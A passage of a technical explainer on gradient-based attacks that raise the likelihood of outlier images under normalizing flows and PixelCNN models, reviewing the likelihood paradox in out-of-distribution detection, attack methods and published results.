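# Gradient attacks that raise the likelihood of outliers under flow and autoregressive image models

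## Exact likelihood and its use for rejecting unusual images

A generative model of images learns from a collection of pictures and can then produce new ones that resemble them. Two families of such models, normalizing flows and autoregressive models, can also compute the exact probability, or probability density, that they assign to any image, including those from outside the collection. This number is the image's likelihood. Kim and Yoon (2026) note in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* that a variational autoencoder typically gives only a lower bound on the likelihood, and a generative adversarial network gives no tractable value.

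Likelihood seems a natural way to filter out unusual images, because images that resemble the training data should get a high value and outliers, which come from some other distribution (hence "out-of-distribution", or OOD), should get a low one. But anyone who has the model can calculate how its likelihood changes with each pixel and adjust an outlier until it scores as well as a real photograph. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) built attacks of this kind on two flows in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*. They had medical imaging in mind, where a system might use likelihood to spot abnormal scans and a fooled detector could lead to a false diagnosis.

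### Flows: the change-of-variables formula

A normalizing flow is an invertible function $f$, made of neural networks, that maps an image $x$ to a vector $z$ of the same length. Training shapes $f$ so that the vectors of real images look like draws from a simple base distribution, usually a standard Gaussian (an independent bell curve around zero for each coordinate). The density of an image then follows from the change-of-variables formula, here as *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) gives it in logarithms:

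$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first part is the base term, the log-density of the mapped vector. For a standard Gaussian it equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$ plus a constant, so it is highest at $z = 0$ and falls as $\|z\|$ grows. The second part, the log-determinant term, uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each coordinate of $z$ with respect to each pixel value. The Jacobian's determinant measures how much $f$ stretches a tiny volume around $x$.

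The stretching matters because $f$ moves probability around without creating any. Take one dimension, and suppose $f$ doubles lengths near $x$. An interval of width 0.1 around $x$ then carries the probability that the base distribution puts on an interval of width 0.2, so the density at $x$ is twice the base density at $z$. An image can therefore get a high likelihood in two ways: its vector lands near the centre of the Gaussian, or $f$ stretches space strongly around it. (Some papers, Pope and colleagues' among them, write the map in the other direction, from $z$ to $x$, and the second term then carries a minus sign.)

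The determinant of a general 3,072 by 3,072 matrix is expensive to compute, so designers restrict $f$ to layers that make it cheap. RealNVP uses coupling layers. Each one splits the input into two halves, $x_a$ and $x_b$, copies $x_b$ unchanged, and feeds it to two neural networks whose outputs $s$ and $t$ rescale and shift the other half:

$$y_a = x_a \odot e^{s(x_b)} + t(x_b), \qquad y_b = x_b$$

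where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Inverting the layer is easy, since $x_b$ is still there to recompute $s$ and $t$. The layer's log-determinant is just the sum of the entries of $s$. A reshuffling step between layers makes sure that the same values do not get copied every time. Glow, which Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018, replaces the fixed reshuffling with a learned one (an invertible 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position). Studies of outliers have mostly used Glow.

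A flow computes an exact density, but over continuous pixel values, while a digital image has whole-number values from 0 to 255. Practitioners therefore add a little random noise, up to one brightness step, to each pixel value. The average log-density of the noisy copies is a lower bound on the log-probability of the digital image.

*SRC-Flow* (2026) describes how diffusion models overtook flows in image quality, but transformer-based designs have revived flows. *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a flow with 3.8 billion parameters, trained at Apple, whose samples approach the quality of those from leading diffusion models. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026) continues this work. STARFlow gives an exact density for the noisy compressed codes of a separate autoencoder, but only a lower bound for the pixels themselves. Despite their names, "flow matching" and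 "rectified flow" models generally give no exact likelihood through change of variables.

### Autoregressive models: the chain rule over pixels

An autoregressive model needs no invertible map. It puts the pixel values in a fixed order, usually row by row from the top left, and predicts each one from those before it. The chain rule of probability turns the predictions into the probability of the whole image, which Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, writes for PixelCNN as

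$$p(x) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

PixelCNN, introduced by van den Oord and colleagues in 2016, outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible brightness levels of the next value in an image. The likelihood of an existing image is the product of the probabilities that the network gave to the levels that actually occur. Masks inside the network hide later pixels from each prediction, so a single pass can produce all the predictions for an existing image, although a new image still has to be generated one value at a time.

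PixelCNN++ (Salimans and colleagues, 2017) keeps the chain rule but changes the form of each prediction. The network outputs the parameters of a mixture of logistic curves, which are smooth and bell-shaped, instead of 256 separate numbers. It then divides the mixture into brightness levels, so neighbouring levels get similar probabilities by construction. Both models give a true probability of a digital image, and computing it requires no determinant. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes flows and autoregressive models as different structural restrictions that both allow the likelihood to be evaluated exactly.

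### Bits per dimension

The probability of any particular image is absurdly small. If an autoregressive model gave probability one half to every correct value in a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, the image as a whole would have probability $2^{-3072}$. Researchers therefore report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the logarithm of the probability or density, and usually divide it by the number of values:

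$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\log_2 p(x)}{3072}$$

The example image scores exactly 1 bit per dimension, which is 3,072 bits over the whole image, or about 2,129 nats (the same quantity in natural logarithms). A lower score means a more likely image. Assigning equal probability to all 256 levels gives a score of 8, the baseline for a model with no information about the data. Flow densities can be put on the same scale by using one brightness step as the unit of length.

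The Glow model of Pope and colleagues averages 3.4 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension between two of these images amounts to 307 bits, which makes one $2^{307}$ times as likely as the other under the model.

### The threshold detector

The idea of rejecting inputs with low density is older than deep generative models. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) traces it to work from the mid-1990s, including a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. The approach is appealing because it doesn't require knowing in advance what the outliers will look like. A classifier trained to separate good images from bad ones needs examples of the bad ones, which may be rare or may come from a future adversary.

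To build the detector, one trains the model on real images, computes the likelihood of other real images, and sets a threshold that only a small share of them, say 5%, fall below. At test time the detector rejects any image whose likelihood is below the threshold. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) lists this quantile rule among several ways to turn a score into a decision. The threshold should be set on images the model has not seen, because a model assigns slightly higher likelihood to its training images. One Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averages 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images and 3.464 on test images, a difference of about 240 bits per image.

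The false positive rate is the share of real images that the detector wrongly rejects. The 5% rule fixes this rate at about 5%, but the share of outliers the detector catches has to be measured. Because that share depends on the threshold, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of outliers caught against the false positive rate over all thresholds. For this detector, the AUROC equals the chance that a random outlier has a higher NLL than a random real image. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means guessing, and a value near 0 means the score separates the two groups well but in the wrong order.

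The rule is one-sided because it rejects images only when their likelihood is too low. An attacker who can raise an image's likelihood therefore doesn't risk rejection by raising it too far. The AUROC can also overstate how well a detector withstands attack, since it measures how well the detector ranks two whole populations, while an attacker only needs to get one image past the threshold.

### House numbers beat photographs without any attack

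In 2018 two groups reported that the detector fails on ordinary images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and scored images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, against 3.464 for unseen CIFAR-10 photographs. The model therefore gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, by about 1.08 bits per dimension or 3,300 bits per image, although it was not trained on such pictures. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted, so a few unusual images could not explain the average. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not remove it.

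The same thing happened with RealNVP and PixelCNN, and with other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) gave handwritten digits 1.833 bits per dimension and its own test images 2.958. The effect occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs the lower likelihood, as one would hope.

*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently found the reversal and reported it as an AUROC. A single Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a random SVHN image a lower likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image in only 7.5% of pairs. Later measurements agree closely across different implementations and across both flow and autoregressive models. All models in the table were trained on CIFAR-10. ResFlow is a flow that uses residual networks instead of coupling layers.

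| Images to detect | Glow, Choi and colleagues | Glow, Serrà and colleagues | PixelCNN++, Serrà and colleagues | Glow, Kim and Yoon | ResFlow, Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| CelebA faces | 0.756 | 0.621 | 0.624 | 0.514 | 0.635 |
| Images of one constant colour | – | 0.024 | 0.006 | – | – |
| Uniform random noise | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | – |

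The row for faces shows that SVHN is not the only bad case. An AUROC between 0.5 and 0.76 is poor, and it varies a good deal between implementations of the same model. Choi and colleagues also scored CIFAR-10 pictures turned upside down and got 50.6%, about what guessing would give. The likelihood has little to do with what a picture shows. Simple, smooth images tend to score high because they lie in regions of high density that real photographs hardly ever occupy.

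The problem remains open. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still cites this "likelihood paradox" as the reason generative models detect outliers less well than dedicated discriminative models.

### Noise as the clean starting point

SVHN is a poor starting point for an attack because the detector would already accept most of its images. Raising their likelihood further would reveal something about the model, but it would not defeat a working filter. Random noise is a better starting point because the detector made no errors on it in two studies. Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 100% for uniform and Gaussian noise under Glow, and Serrà and colleagues found the same for uniform noise under Glow and PixelCNN++.

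Uniform noise should receive a lower likelihood than photographs on average, because its entropy is 8 bits per dimension and no model can average fewer bits on data than the data's entropy. CIFAR-10 photographs average well under 4. Glow does far worse on noise than this bound requires. In the experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues, random images averaged 15.773 bits per dimension, nearly double the 8 bits they would get from a model that gives every pixel value equal probability.

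Kim and Yoon tested Glow models trained on several image collections with Gaussian noise of varying strength, and the AUROC approached 1 only as the noise grew stronger. Very faint noise is close to a constant image, and Nalisnick and colleagues measured only 0.589 bits per dimension for constant grey, which is a high likelihood. A fair test therefore needs noise over the full brightness range.

The bound also constrains only the average over all noise images. It does not rule out a high likelihood for a particular image that still looks like noise, and a gradient search looks for such images. For the Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues, the search would have to lower the negative log-likelihood from 15.8 to 3.5 bits per dimension, a difference of roughly 37,800 bits per image.

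## How the attack is built: objective, gradient and allowed changes

A likelihood-raising attack starts from an outlier $x$ and searches for the change $d$ that gives the altered image the highest likelihood, while $d$ stays inside some allowed set $S$:

$$\max_{d \in S}\ \log p(x+d)$$

Pope and colleagues derived this problem from a standard attack on classifiers by replacing the classifier's loss with the log-likelihood. The objective is then the detector's score, so every increase brings the image closer to being accepted. An attack that lowers the likelihood, making a real image score as unusual, is the same search with the sign of the objective reversed.

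An attacker can add further terms to the objective. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) looked for images that fool a classifier and also get past a PixelCNN filter, by minimizing the usual classifier-attack objective plus a weight $\lambda$ times the negative log-likelihood. In *Investigating the Adversarial Robustness of Density Estimation Using the Probability Flow ODE*, Arvinte, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) tried a reward for high-frequency detail, so that the search could not raise the likelihood just by smoothing the image. They attacked a diffusion model, whose density has to be estimated by solving a differential equation numerically, so their results apply to the flows discussed here only by analogy.

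### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and returns the image to the allowed set after each one. PGD minimizes the NLL, which is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood. The attacker needs the model's weights and chooses a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $T$.

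1. Start from the outlier $x$, or from $x$ plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each pixel value by $\alpha$, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Project: if a value now differs from its starting value by more than $\epsilon$, set it back to the limit.
5. Clip any value below 0 or above 255 to the valid range.
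6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until $T$ steps are done.
7. Round every value to a whole number, so that the result is an ordinary 8-bit image.
8. Score the rounded image again, in the way the detector would score it.

Steps 2 to 5 fit in one line:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \text{clip}_{[0,255]}\Big(\text{clip}_{[x-\epsilon,\,x+\epsilon]}\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x \log p(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

Step 3 uses the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. For a small change $d$, the log-likelihood rises by about $\sum_i g_i d_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel value $i$. If no value may move by more than $\alpha$, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient, which gives $\alpha \sum_i |g_i|$. With 3,072 values in the sum, the total gain can be large even when each change is tiny.

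The search needs at least $\epsilon/\alpha$ steps to use up the budget. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) applied the same kind of step to classifiers, with $\alpha = 1$ and 10 steps for a budget of 8. Pope and colleagues ran their outlier attack for 100 steps and their likelihood-lowering tests on CIFAR-10 for 32. Some researchers replace the sign step with Adam, an optimizer that scales each coordinate's step using a running record of its past gradients. Uesato and colleagues found that Adam tends to converge faster in attacks on classifiers. They started from a random point in the ball in case the gradient near the original image was misleading.

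PGD is not guaranteed to find the best image in the allowed set, so if it fails to find a likely outlier, the set may still contain one. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the true worst case and the worst case the attack finds. They showed that this gap was large for several classifier defences.

### Rounding and re-scoring

Steps 7 and 8 are easy to skip, but a reported likelihood can be misleading without them. The optimizer works with real numbers, while an image file stores whole numbers, so the result has to be rounded. Rounding shifts each value by at most half a brightness level, which is small compared with a budget of 8, but it affects thousands of values at once and does not follow the gradient. If the starting values and $\epsilon$ are whole numbers, rounding cannot take the image outside its budget. Starting from whole numbers with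 $\alpha = 1$ avoids the need for rounding, because the values stay whole at every step.

A flow outputs a density, which can exceed 1 at a single point, so the NLL there can fall below zero. The average log-density over an image's noisy copies cannot exceed zero, because it is a lower bound on the log-probability of the digital image. An attack that optimizes one exact point may land on a narrow spike in density that contributes little to the average. To avoid this, the attack can draw fresh noise at each gradient step and average the final score over several draws. Uesato and colleagues similarly used a new random draw for every step when they attacked randomized classifiers.

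Noise in the score can also be a practical problem. Pope and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 Glow model gave varying likelihoods for the same setup under attacks with budgets of 8 and above, but that the variation was negligible at smaller budgets. They attributed the randomness to the noise added to the pixels and the random initialization of Glow's 1×1 convolutions. Computing the determinant in a more stable way helped.

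The threshold and the attacked image's score must also come from the same scoring procedure. In *PixelCNN++*, Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) trained their model once with discrete brightness levels and once with added noise and a continuous density, keeping other settings equal. The first version scored 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and the second 3.11 (an upper bound on its true score), a difference of nearly 600 bits per image on the same images.

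Arvinte and colleagues show why re-scoring matters, though on their diffusion model. They ran the attack with a fast 21-step solver, then scored the result with an accurate 1,001-step solver and fresh randomness. The log-density of one image from an unrestricted attack fell from 4.88 to 3.72 per dimension. Glow and PixelCNN have no such solver error, so the main things left to check are rounding, added noise and limited numerical precision.

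### Which changes are allowed

The choice of $S$ determines what a successful attack means. The most cautious choice is a small ball around an outlier, in which each pixel value may change by at most $\epsilon$. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) used a radius of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, about 2.5 brightness levels, around images of house numbers and faces. A house number altered this slightly is still a house number, so the attack has not turned it into a legitimate input.

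Restricting the attack to a ball around random noise gives the same certainty but a much harder starting point. Pope and colleagues drew each value uniformly between 0 and 255 and let the attack change it by up to 8 levels. These values have a standard deviation of about 74, so an image altered this little still looks like noise. Arvinte and colleagues used noise closer to mid-grey and allowed larger changes, of up to about 20 levels, chosen so that the search would seldom reach the limits of the pixel range.

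The largest possible set of allowed images is the whole pixel range. The starting image then only determines where the search begins, and the result may look nothing like it. The search might even arrive at a picture that resembles the training data, for which a high likelihood would be correct, so someone has to check that the result is still an outlier. Jayaram and Thickstun (2021), in *Parallel and Flexible Sampling from Autoregressive Models via Langevin Dynamics*, show that this is possible by generating images from white noise, following the gradient of an autoregressive model's log-likelihood. The main difference from an attack is that they add new random noise at every step, which makes the result a sample from the model's distribution, whereas pure ascent moves toward a peak in the likelihood.

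With a flow, the attacker can also search among latent vectors. The attack maps the image to $z = f(x)$, adds a limited change $d$, and maps the result back to pixels with $x' = f^{-1}(z + d)$. *Black-box Adversarial Example Generation with Normalizing Flows* (2020) describes such a search around an image's latent vector in a pretrained flow, but its aim was to fool classifiers. Arvinte and colleagues used the idea to raise likelihood in their diffusion model, limiting the change in each latent coordinate to 0.16.

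A latent ball limits the change in the base term, but the image may still change beyond recognition. If each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector moves up to 0.16 towards zero, the base term improves by only about 0.17 bits per dimension on average. Any larger gain has to come from the log-determinant term. The inverted image can also fall outside the valid pixel range, and clipping it changes its latent vector, which is another reason to re-score.

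Yoon and colleagues also defined sets by what a viewer would still recognize. One set contains every version of an outlier made by rotating it up to 45 degrees, shifting it up to 10 pixels, rescaling it and shearing it. Five numbers describe each version. Another set varies brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, which takes four numbers. A third contains every image that a generator trained on the outliers can produce from a 64-number code. These sets have far fewer dimensions than a pixel ball but include images much further from the original.

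The main likelihood-raising searches use quite different settings. The table lists them, with pixel budgets converted to the 0 to 255 scale.

| Search | Model | Start | Budget | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | Glow | Uniform noise | 8 | 100 |
| Yoon and colleagues, pixel ball | Glow, PixelCNN++ | House numbers, faces | 2.55 | 20,000, without gradients |
| Yoon and colleagues, colour | Glow, PixelCNN++ | House numbers, faces | Four colour settings | 2,000, without gradients |
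| Arvinte and colleagues, near a photograph | Diffusion | CIFAR-10 photograph | About 8 | Up to 500 |
| Arvinte and colleagues, random region | Diffusion | Gaussian noise | About 20 | Up to 500 |
| Arvinte and colleagues, unrestricted | Diffusion | Mid-grey | Whole pixel range | Up to 500 |
| Arvinte and colleagues, latent | Diffusion | Latent vector of an image | 0.16 per latent coordinate | Up to 500 |

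### The gradient in a flow

A flow's log-density has two parts, so its gradient does too. Write $J$ for the Jacobian of $f$ at $x$. With a standard Gaussian as the base distribution,

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = -J^{\top} f(x) + \nabla_x \log|\det J|$$

The first part moves the pixels so that the latent vector shrinks towards the origin. The second part moves them towards places where $f$ stretches space more. The attacker doesn't have to write out $J$, because backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network, computes both parts in one forward and one backward pass.

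A single coupling layer, with $y_a = x_a \odot e^{s} + t$ and $x_b$ unchanged, shows how the two parts interact. If this were the whole flow, the log-density would be, up to a constant,

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac12\|y_a\|^2 - \tfrac12\|x_b\|^2 + \sum_j s_j$$

The values in $x_a$ affect only the base term, and their gradient is $-y_a \odot e^{s}$. The values in $x_b$ enter everywhere, and their gradient is

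$$-x_b + \sum_j \Big[\big(1 - y_{a,j}\,x_{a,j}\,e^{s_j}\big)\,\nabla s_j - y_{a,j}\,\nabla t_j\Big]$$

where $\nabla s_j$ and $\nabla t_j$ are the gradients of the two network outputs with respect to $x_b$. The 1 in the inner bracket is the reward from the log-determinant for raising $s_j$, and the term after it is the effect of the same change on the base term. Raising $s_j$ pays off as long as $y_{a,j}\,x_{a,j}\,e^{s_j}$ stays below 1. In a deep flow the next layer transforms the values that this one left alone, so nearly every pixel affects both terms. Glow's 1×1 convolutions also contribute to the log-determinant, but their contribution is the same for every image, so only the coupling layers give that term a gradient.

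An attacker can drop one term from the objective to see how much that term matters. Arvinte and colleagues did this on the diffusion model, whose density also consists of a base term and a volume term. In random regions of pixel space, the attack on the full density was unstable and sometimes diverged. Optimizing the base term alone converged much more steadily and did at least as well on the full density. They took the instability as a sign of gradient masking, meaning that the model's gradients guide a search poorly even though better inputs exist.

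### The gradient in an autoregressive model

In an autoregressive model, the log-likelihood is a sum of one term per pixel value. The value $x_i$ appears in its own term, as the outcome that the network had to predict, and in later terms, as part of the context:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{\partial x_i}$$

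Here $x_{<i}$ stands for all values before $x_i$. Changing a pixel can make it fit better with the pixels before it and make later pixels easier to predict. Values near the top left influence many predictions, and the last value influences only its own. The network's field of view limits how far a value's direct influence reaches. Salimans and colleagues found that a small PixelCNN++ still reached 3.11 bits per dimension when each prediction could use only a patch 11 pixels wide and 5 high, plus 5 pixels to the left. In such a model, the gradient for a pixel depends mostly on nearby pixels.

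Each gradient step is fast even though generation is slow, since a single pass scores all the pixels of an existing image.

### Why the output layer matters

The first term of that gradient, a value's effect on its own prediction, depends on how the model expresses its predictions. The original PixelCNN uses a 256-way softmax, which turns 256 network outputs $f_0, \dots, f_{255}$ into probabilities that add up to one:

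$$p(x_i = k \mid x_{<i}) = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{255} e^{f_\ell}}$$

The pixel value appears here only as the index $k$, which selects one of the 256 numbers, and an index has no derivative. Suppose the network gives level 128 a probability of 0.3 and level 127 a probability of 0.01. Moving a pixel from 127 to 128 would raise its probability thirtyfold, but backpropagation misses this gain and captures only the pixel's effect on the predictions for later pixels. Jayaram and Thickstun go further and say that the distribution exists only at separate brightness levels, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is not well defined.

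This may explain a failure that Song and colleagues ran into. Their method, PixelDefend, cleans up images altered to fool a classifier. It searches within a small ball for the image with the highest PixelCNN likelihood, which is mathematically the same problem as the attack. They used the PixelCNN++ code but changed its output back to a softmax. They then tried L-BFGS-B, a gradient method that also estimates curvature and respects limits on each variable, on 10 altered images with 100 random starts each. It lowered the likelihood for most starts, which they blamed on a "rugged gradient landscape".

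Their replacement was a greedy search that goes through the image row by row and channel by channel. For each value, it computes the 256 probabilities given the values already changed and picks the most probable level within the budget. The CIFAR-10 budget of 16 leaves at most 33 levels to choose from. Each choice accounts for the current value's own probability but ignores its effect on later pixels, which is the only effect the softmax gradient captures. The search raised likelihoods reliably, at 3.6 images per second with cached computations, but it is not guaranteed to find the most likely image in the ball.

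Uesato and colleagues got gradients to work on the same problem by changing the output layer. They used the mixture of logistics from PixelCNN++, in which the probability of level $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{x + 0.5 - \mu_k}{s_k}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{x - 0.5 - \mu_k}{s_k}\right)\right]$$

Each of the $K$ bell-shaped curves has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $s_k$, which the network computes from earlier pixels. Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The formula gives the share of the mixture that lies within half a level of $x$. It is smooth in $x$, so one can evaluate it between whole levels and differentiate it. For a single curve with centre 128 and width 4, a pixel at 120 has a probability of about 0.026, and the gradient of its log-probability is about +0.19 nats per level. At 128 the probability is about 0.062 and the gradient is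 zero.

Levels 0 and 255 are exceptions because level 0 covers all values below 0.5 and level 255 covers all values above 254.5. The probability therefore jumps at these two levels, and rounding a value to either one can change the score.

These experiments don't fully isolate the effect of the output layer, because Song and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues also used different optimizers. But the missing derivative is a mathematical fact, and Uesato and colleagues identify continuous predictions as the condition under which gradient descent worked. A softmax output therefore makes the attack harder to run, but it doesn't show that outliers with high likelihood are rare.

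Jayaram and Thickstun get gradients from a softmax model by spreading each of the 256 levels into a narrow Gaussian of width $\sigma$, which turns the prediction into a smooth mixture. They fine-tune a copy of the model on images with the same amount of noise, follow its gradient, and then reduce $\sigma$ in stages. An attacker using this method would be increasing the likelihood under a smoothed substitute, and would need to score the final image with the original model.

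### Search without gradients

Sometimes an attacker has no useful gradient. The detector may return only a score, or it may contain a step that one cannot differentiate, such as JPEG compression. The gradient may also vanish on its way through a very long computation. Uesato and colleagues met the last case when they attacked PixelDefend together with the classifier behind it. They used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates the gradient from scores alone:

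1. Draw a vector $v$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ at random.
2. Score the two images $x + hv$ and $x - hv$ for a small $h$.
3. Divide the difference of the scores by $2h$ and multiply by $v$ to get an estimate of the whole gradient.
4. Average the estimates over several random vectors, take a step, and project as in PGD.

Two scores yield an estimate for all 3,072 pixel values at once. To see why, let $g$ be the true gradient. The estimate for value $i$ is approximately

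$$\Big(\sum_j g_j v_j\Big) v_i = g_i + \sum_{j \ne i} g_j v_j v_i$$

SPSA's estimate for each image value combines the derivative the attacker wants with noise from the other 3,071 values. The noise has random signs, so it averages to zero, but only over many draws. Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free optimizers as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient methods. These optimizers may also add little when a model is differentiable. On one robustly trained classifier, SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

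Coordinate search estimates the slope for randomly chosen pixel values. Yoon and colleagues used it for their pixel ball, with 20,000 steps per image and a step size that halved every 2,000 steps. They warn that it should be weaker than an attack with gradients, so a small effect in their test would not show that PGD's effect is also small. It is also slower: at the speeds they measured, 20,000 likelihood evaluations take about three minutes for Glow and one minute for PixelCNN++, and the search may need more than one evaluation per step.

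For colours, rotations and generated images, Yoon and colleagues switched to the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm because coordinate search got stuck in local optima. The algorithm proposes a random change to the few parameters and accepts it if the NLL falls. It can also accept a change that raises the NLL, with a probability that shrinks as the rise gets larger, so the search can escape local optima. After 2,000 proposals, the attacker keeps the most likely image visited.

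### Three standards of success

An attack can succeed in a weak or a strong sense, and papers do not always make clear which they mean. The weakest standard requires only that the outlier pass the detector's threshold. For the PixelCNN of Uesato and colleagues, a threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension rejects 1% of real images. The average test image scores 3.02, so an outlier could be about 5,100 bits less likely than the average test image and still pass. Song and colleagues report a similar tail for their PixelCNN, in which 175 of 10,000 test images scored above 4.5 bits per dimension.

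A stricter standard asks the outlier to match the median real image. Song and colleagues provide a convenient measure for this. They count the number $T$ of training images, out of $N$, that are no more likely than the input, and compute

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

An input whose likelihood is at the median for real images gets a value of about 0.5, and one whose likelihood is below that of nearly all real images gets a value near 0. Pope and colleagues call the likelihoods of their attacked noise "on-par" with those of real images, which could mean that they match the average or only that they fall within the normal range. An attacker who suspects that the detector also rejects unusually high likelihoods would stop the ascent at the median, since that is the safest target.

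The strongest standard for an attack is to produce an outlier with a higher likelihood than every real image. Yoon and colleagues measure this with MinRank, the number of test images, out of 10,000, that are more likely than the best outlier found, so a MinRank of 0 meets the standard. Because MinRank reflects only the best outlier from a whole run, it doesn't describe typical ones. It also has to be compared with the rank of unaltered outliers, because the best unaltered house-number image already has rank 8 under Glow and rank 0 under PixelCNN++.

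The AUROC mixes these standards. Suppose an attack gives 30% of outliers the same distribution of likelihoods as real images and leaves the rest easy to detect. The AUROC would be 0.85, which looks respectable, but at a 5% false positive rate the detector would miss more than a quarter of the outliers.

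## Small perturbations: what was measured on flows and PixelCNN

Pope and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and LSUN Bedroom (photographs of bedrooms), and RealNVP on LSUN Bedroom and CelebA. They then used PGD to raise the likelihood of noise and to lower the likelihood of real images. They tested the lowering attack much more thoroughly. For the raising attack, which is the one that threatens a filter against outliers, they report only example images with their scores.

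### From 11 to 4.2 bits per dimension

The clearest example is a single image of uniform noise under the CIFAR-10 Glow. Pope and colleagues report that the attack lowered its NLL from 11 bits per dimension to 4.2. They state a budget of 8 levels only for the photograph in the same figure, but the noise very probably had the same budget, because they say the likelihood-raising attack succeeds at 8.

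A gain of 6.8 bits per dimension comes to about 20,900 bits over the image's 3,072 values, so under the model the altered noise is $2^{20900}$ times as likely as the original. No value moved by more than 8 levels, so the log-likelihood rose by at least 0.85 bits, on average, for each level that a value moved. The picture hardly changes. Taken by itself, the added pattern has at most about 1% of the noise's variance, which is roughly 5,400 squared levels.

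The average CIFAR-10 test image scores 3.4 bits per dimension under the same model. The attack therefore closed 6.8 of the 7.6 bits per dimension between this noise image and the average test image, or nearly 90% of the gap.

How much an attack must raise the likelihood of noise depends on the Glow model. Random images averaged 15.8 bits per dimension under the Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues, nearly 5 more than Pope and colleagues' example. An attack that lowered this average by the same 6.8 would leave the noise at 9, and any sensible threshold would still reject it. But a model that penalizes noise more heavily may also have steeper gradients, which would help the attack. Nobody seems to have run the same attack on both models.

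One example is weak evidence, though it is stronger for noise than it would be for photographs. Two images of uniform noise have nearly the same statistics, so they should have similar scores before the attack. The attack's outcome could still vary from image to image, especially since Pope and colleagues saw unstable scores on this model at budgets of 8 and above. Besides the noise image at 4.2, they show rows of attacked noise at increasing budgets for the CIFAR-10 and LSUN Glow models. They don't report an average over many noise images, a success rate or an AUROC.

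The abstract also goes further than the results when it describes both Glow and RealNVP as extremely sensitive to both types of attack. The paper's RealNVP results all concern attacks that lower likelihood, and the bounded attack that raises it has been demonstrated only on Glow.

### Whether attacked noise is on a par with photographs

Pope and colleagues call noise attacked with a budget of 8 "on-par", which is generous if they mean on par with the average real image. The attacked noise scores 4.2 bits per dimension and the average test image scores 3.4, so the noise is about 2,500 bits less likely. The frog photograph that illustrates their lowering attack scores 1.6, so the noise is about 8,000 bits less likely than the frog.

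The frog also shows how widely the scores of real images vary, and a threshold has to allow for that spread. Pope and colleagues don't report the spread for their Glow, but the PixelCNN of Uesato and colleagues offers a rough guide. Its 1% threshold is 1.66 bits per dimension above its average test score, and the same distance would put the Glow's 1% threshold at about 5.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 5% threshold would be near 4.6, and about one real photograph in eight would score worse than 4.2. On these assumptions, the attacked noise passes the filter comfortably but isn't a typical image.

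It could hardly have done much better. At a budget of 8, a counting argument rules out a match with the average photograph for almost all uniform noise, whatever the model and whatever the attack. The probabilities of all digital images add up to 1, so at most $2^{3072t}$ images can have an NLL of $t$ bits per dimension or less. Each of these likely images is within reach of at most $17^{3072}$ starting images, because a value that may move 8 levels up or down has 17 possible positions. There are $256^{3072}$ possible noise images, so the share of them with a likely image in reach is at most

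$$\left(\frac{17 \cdot 2^{t}}{256}\right)^{3072}$$

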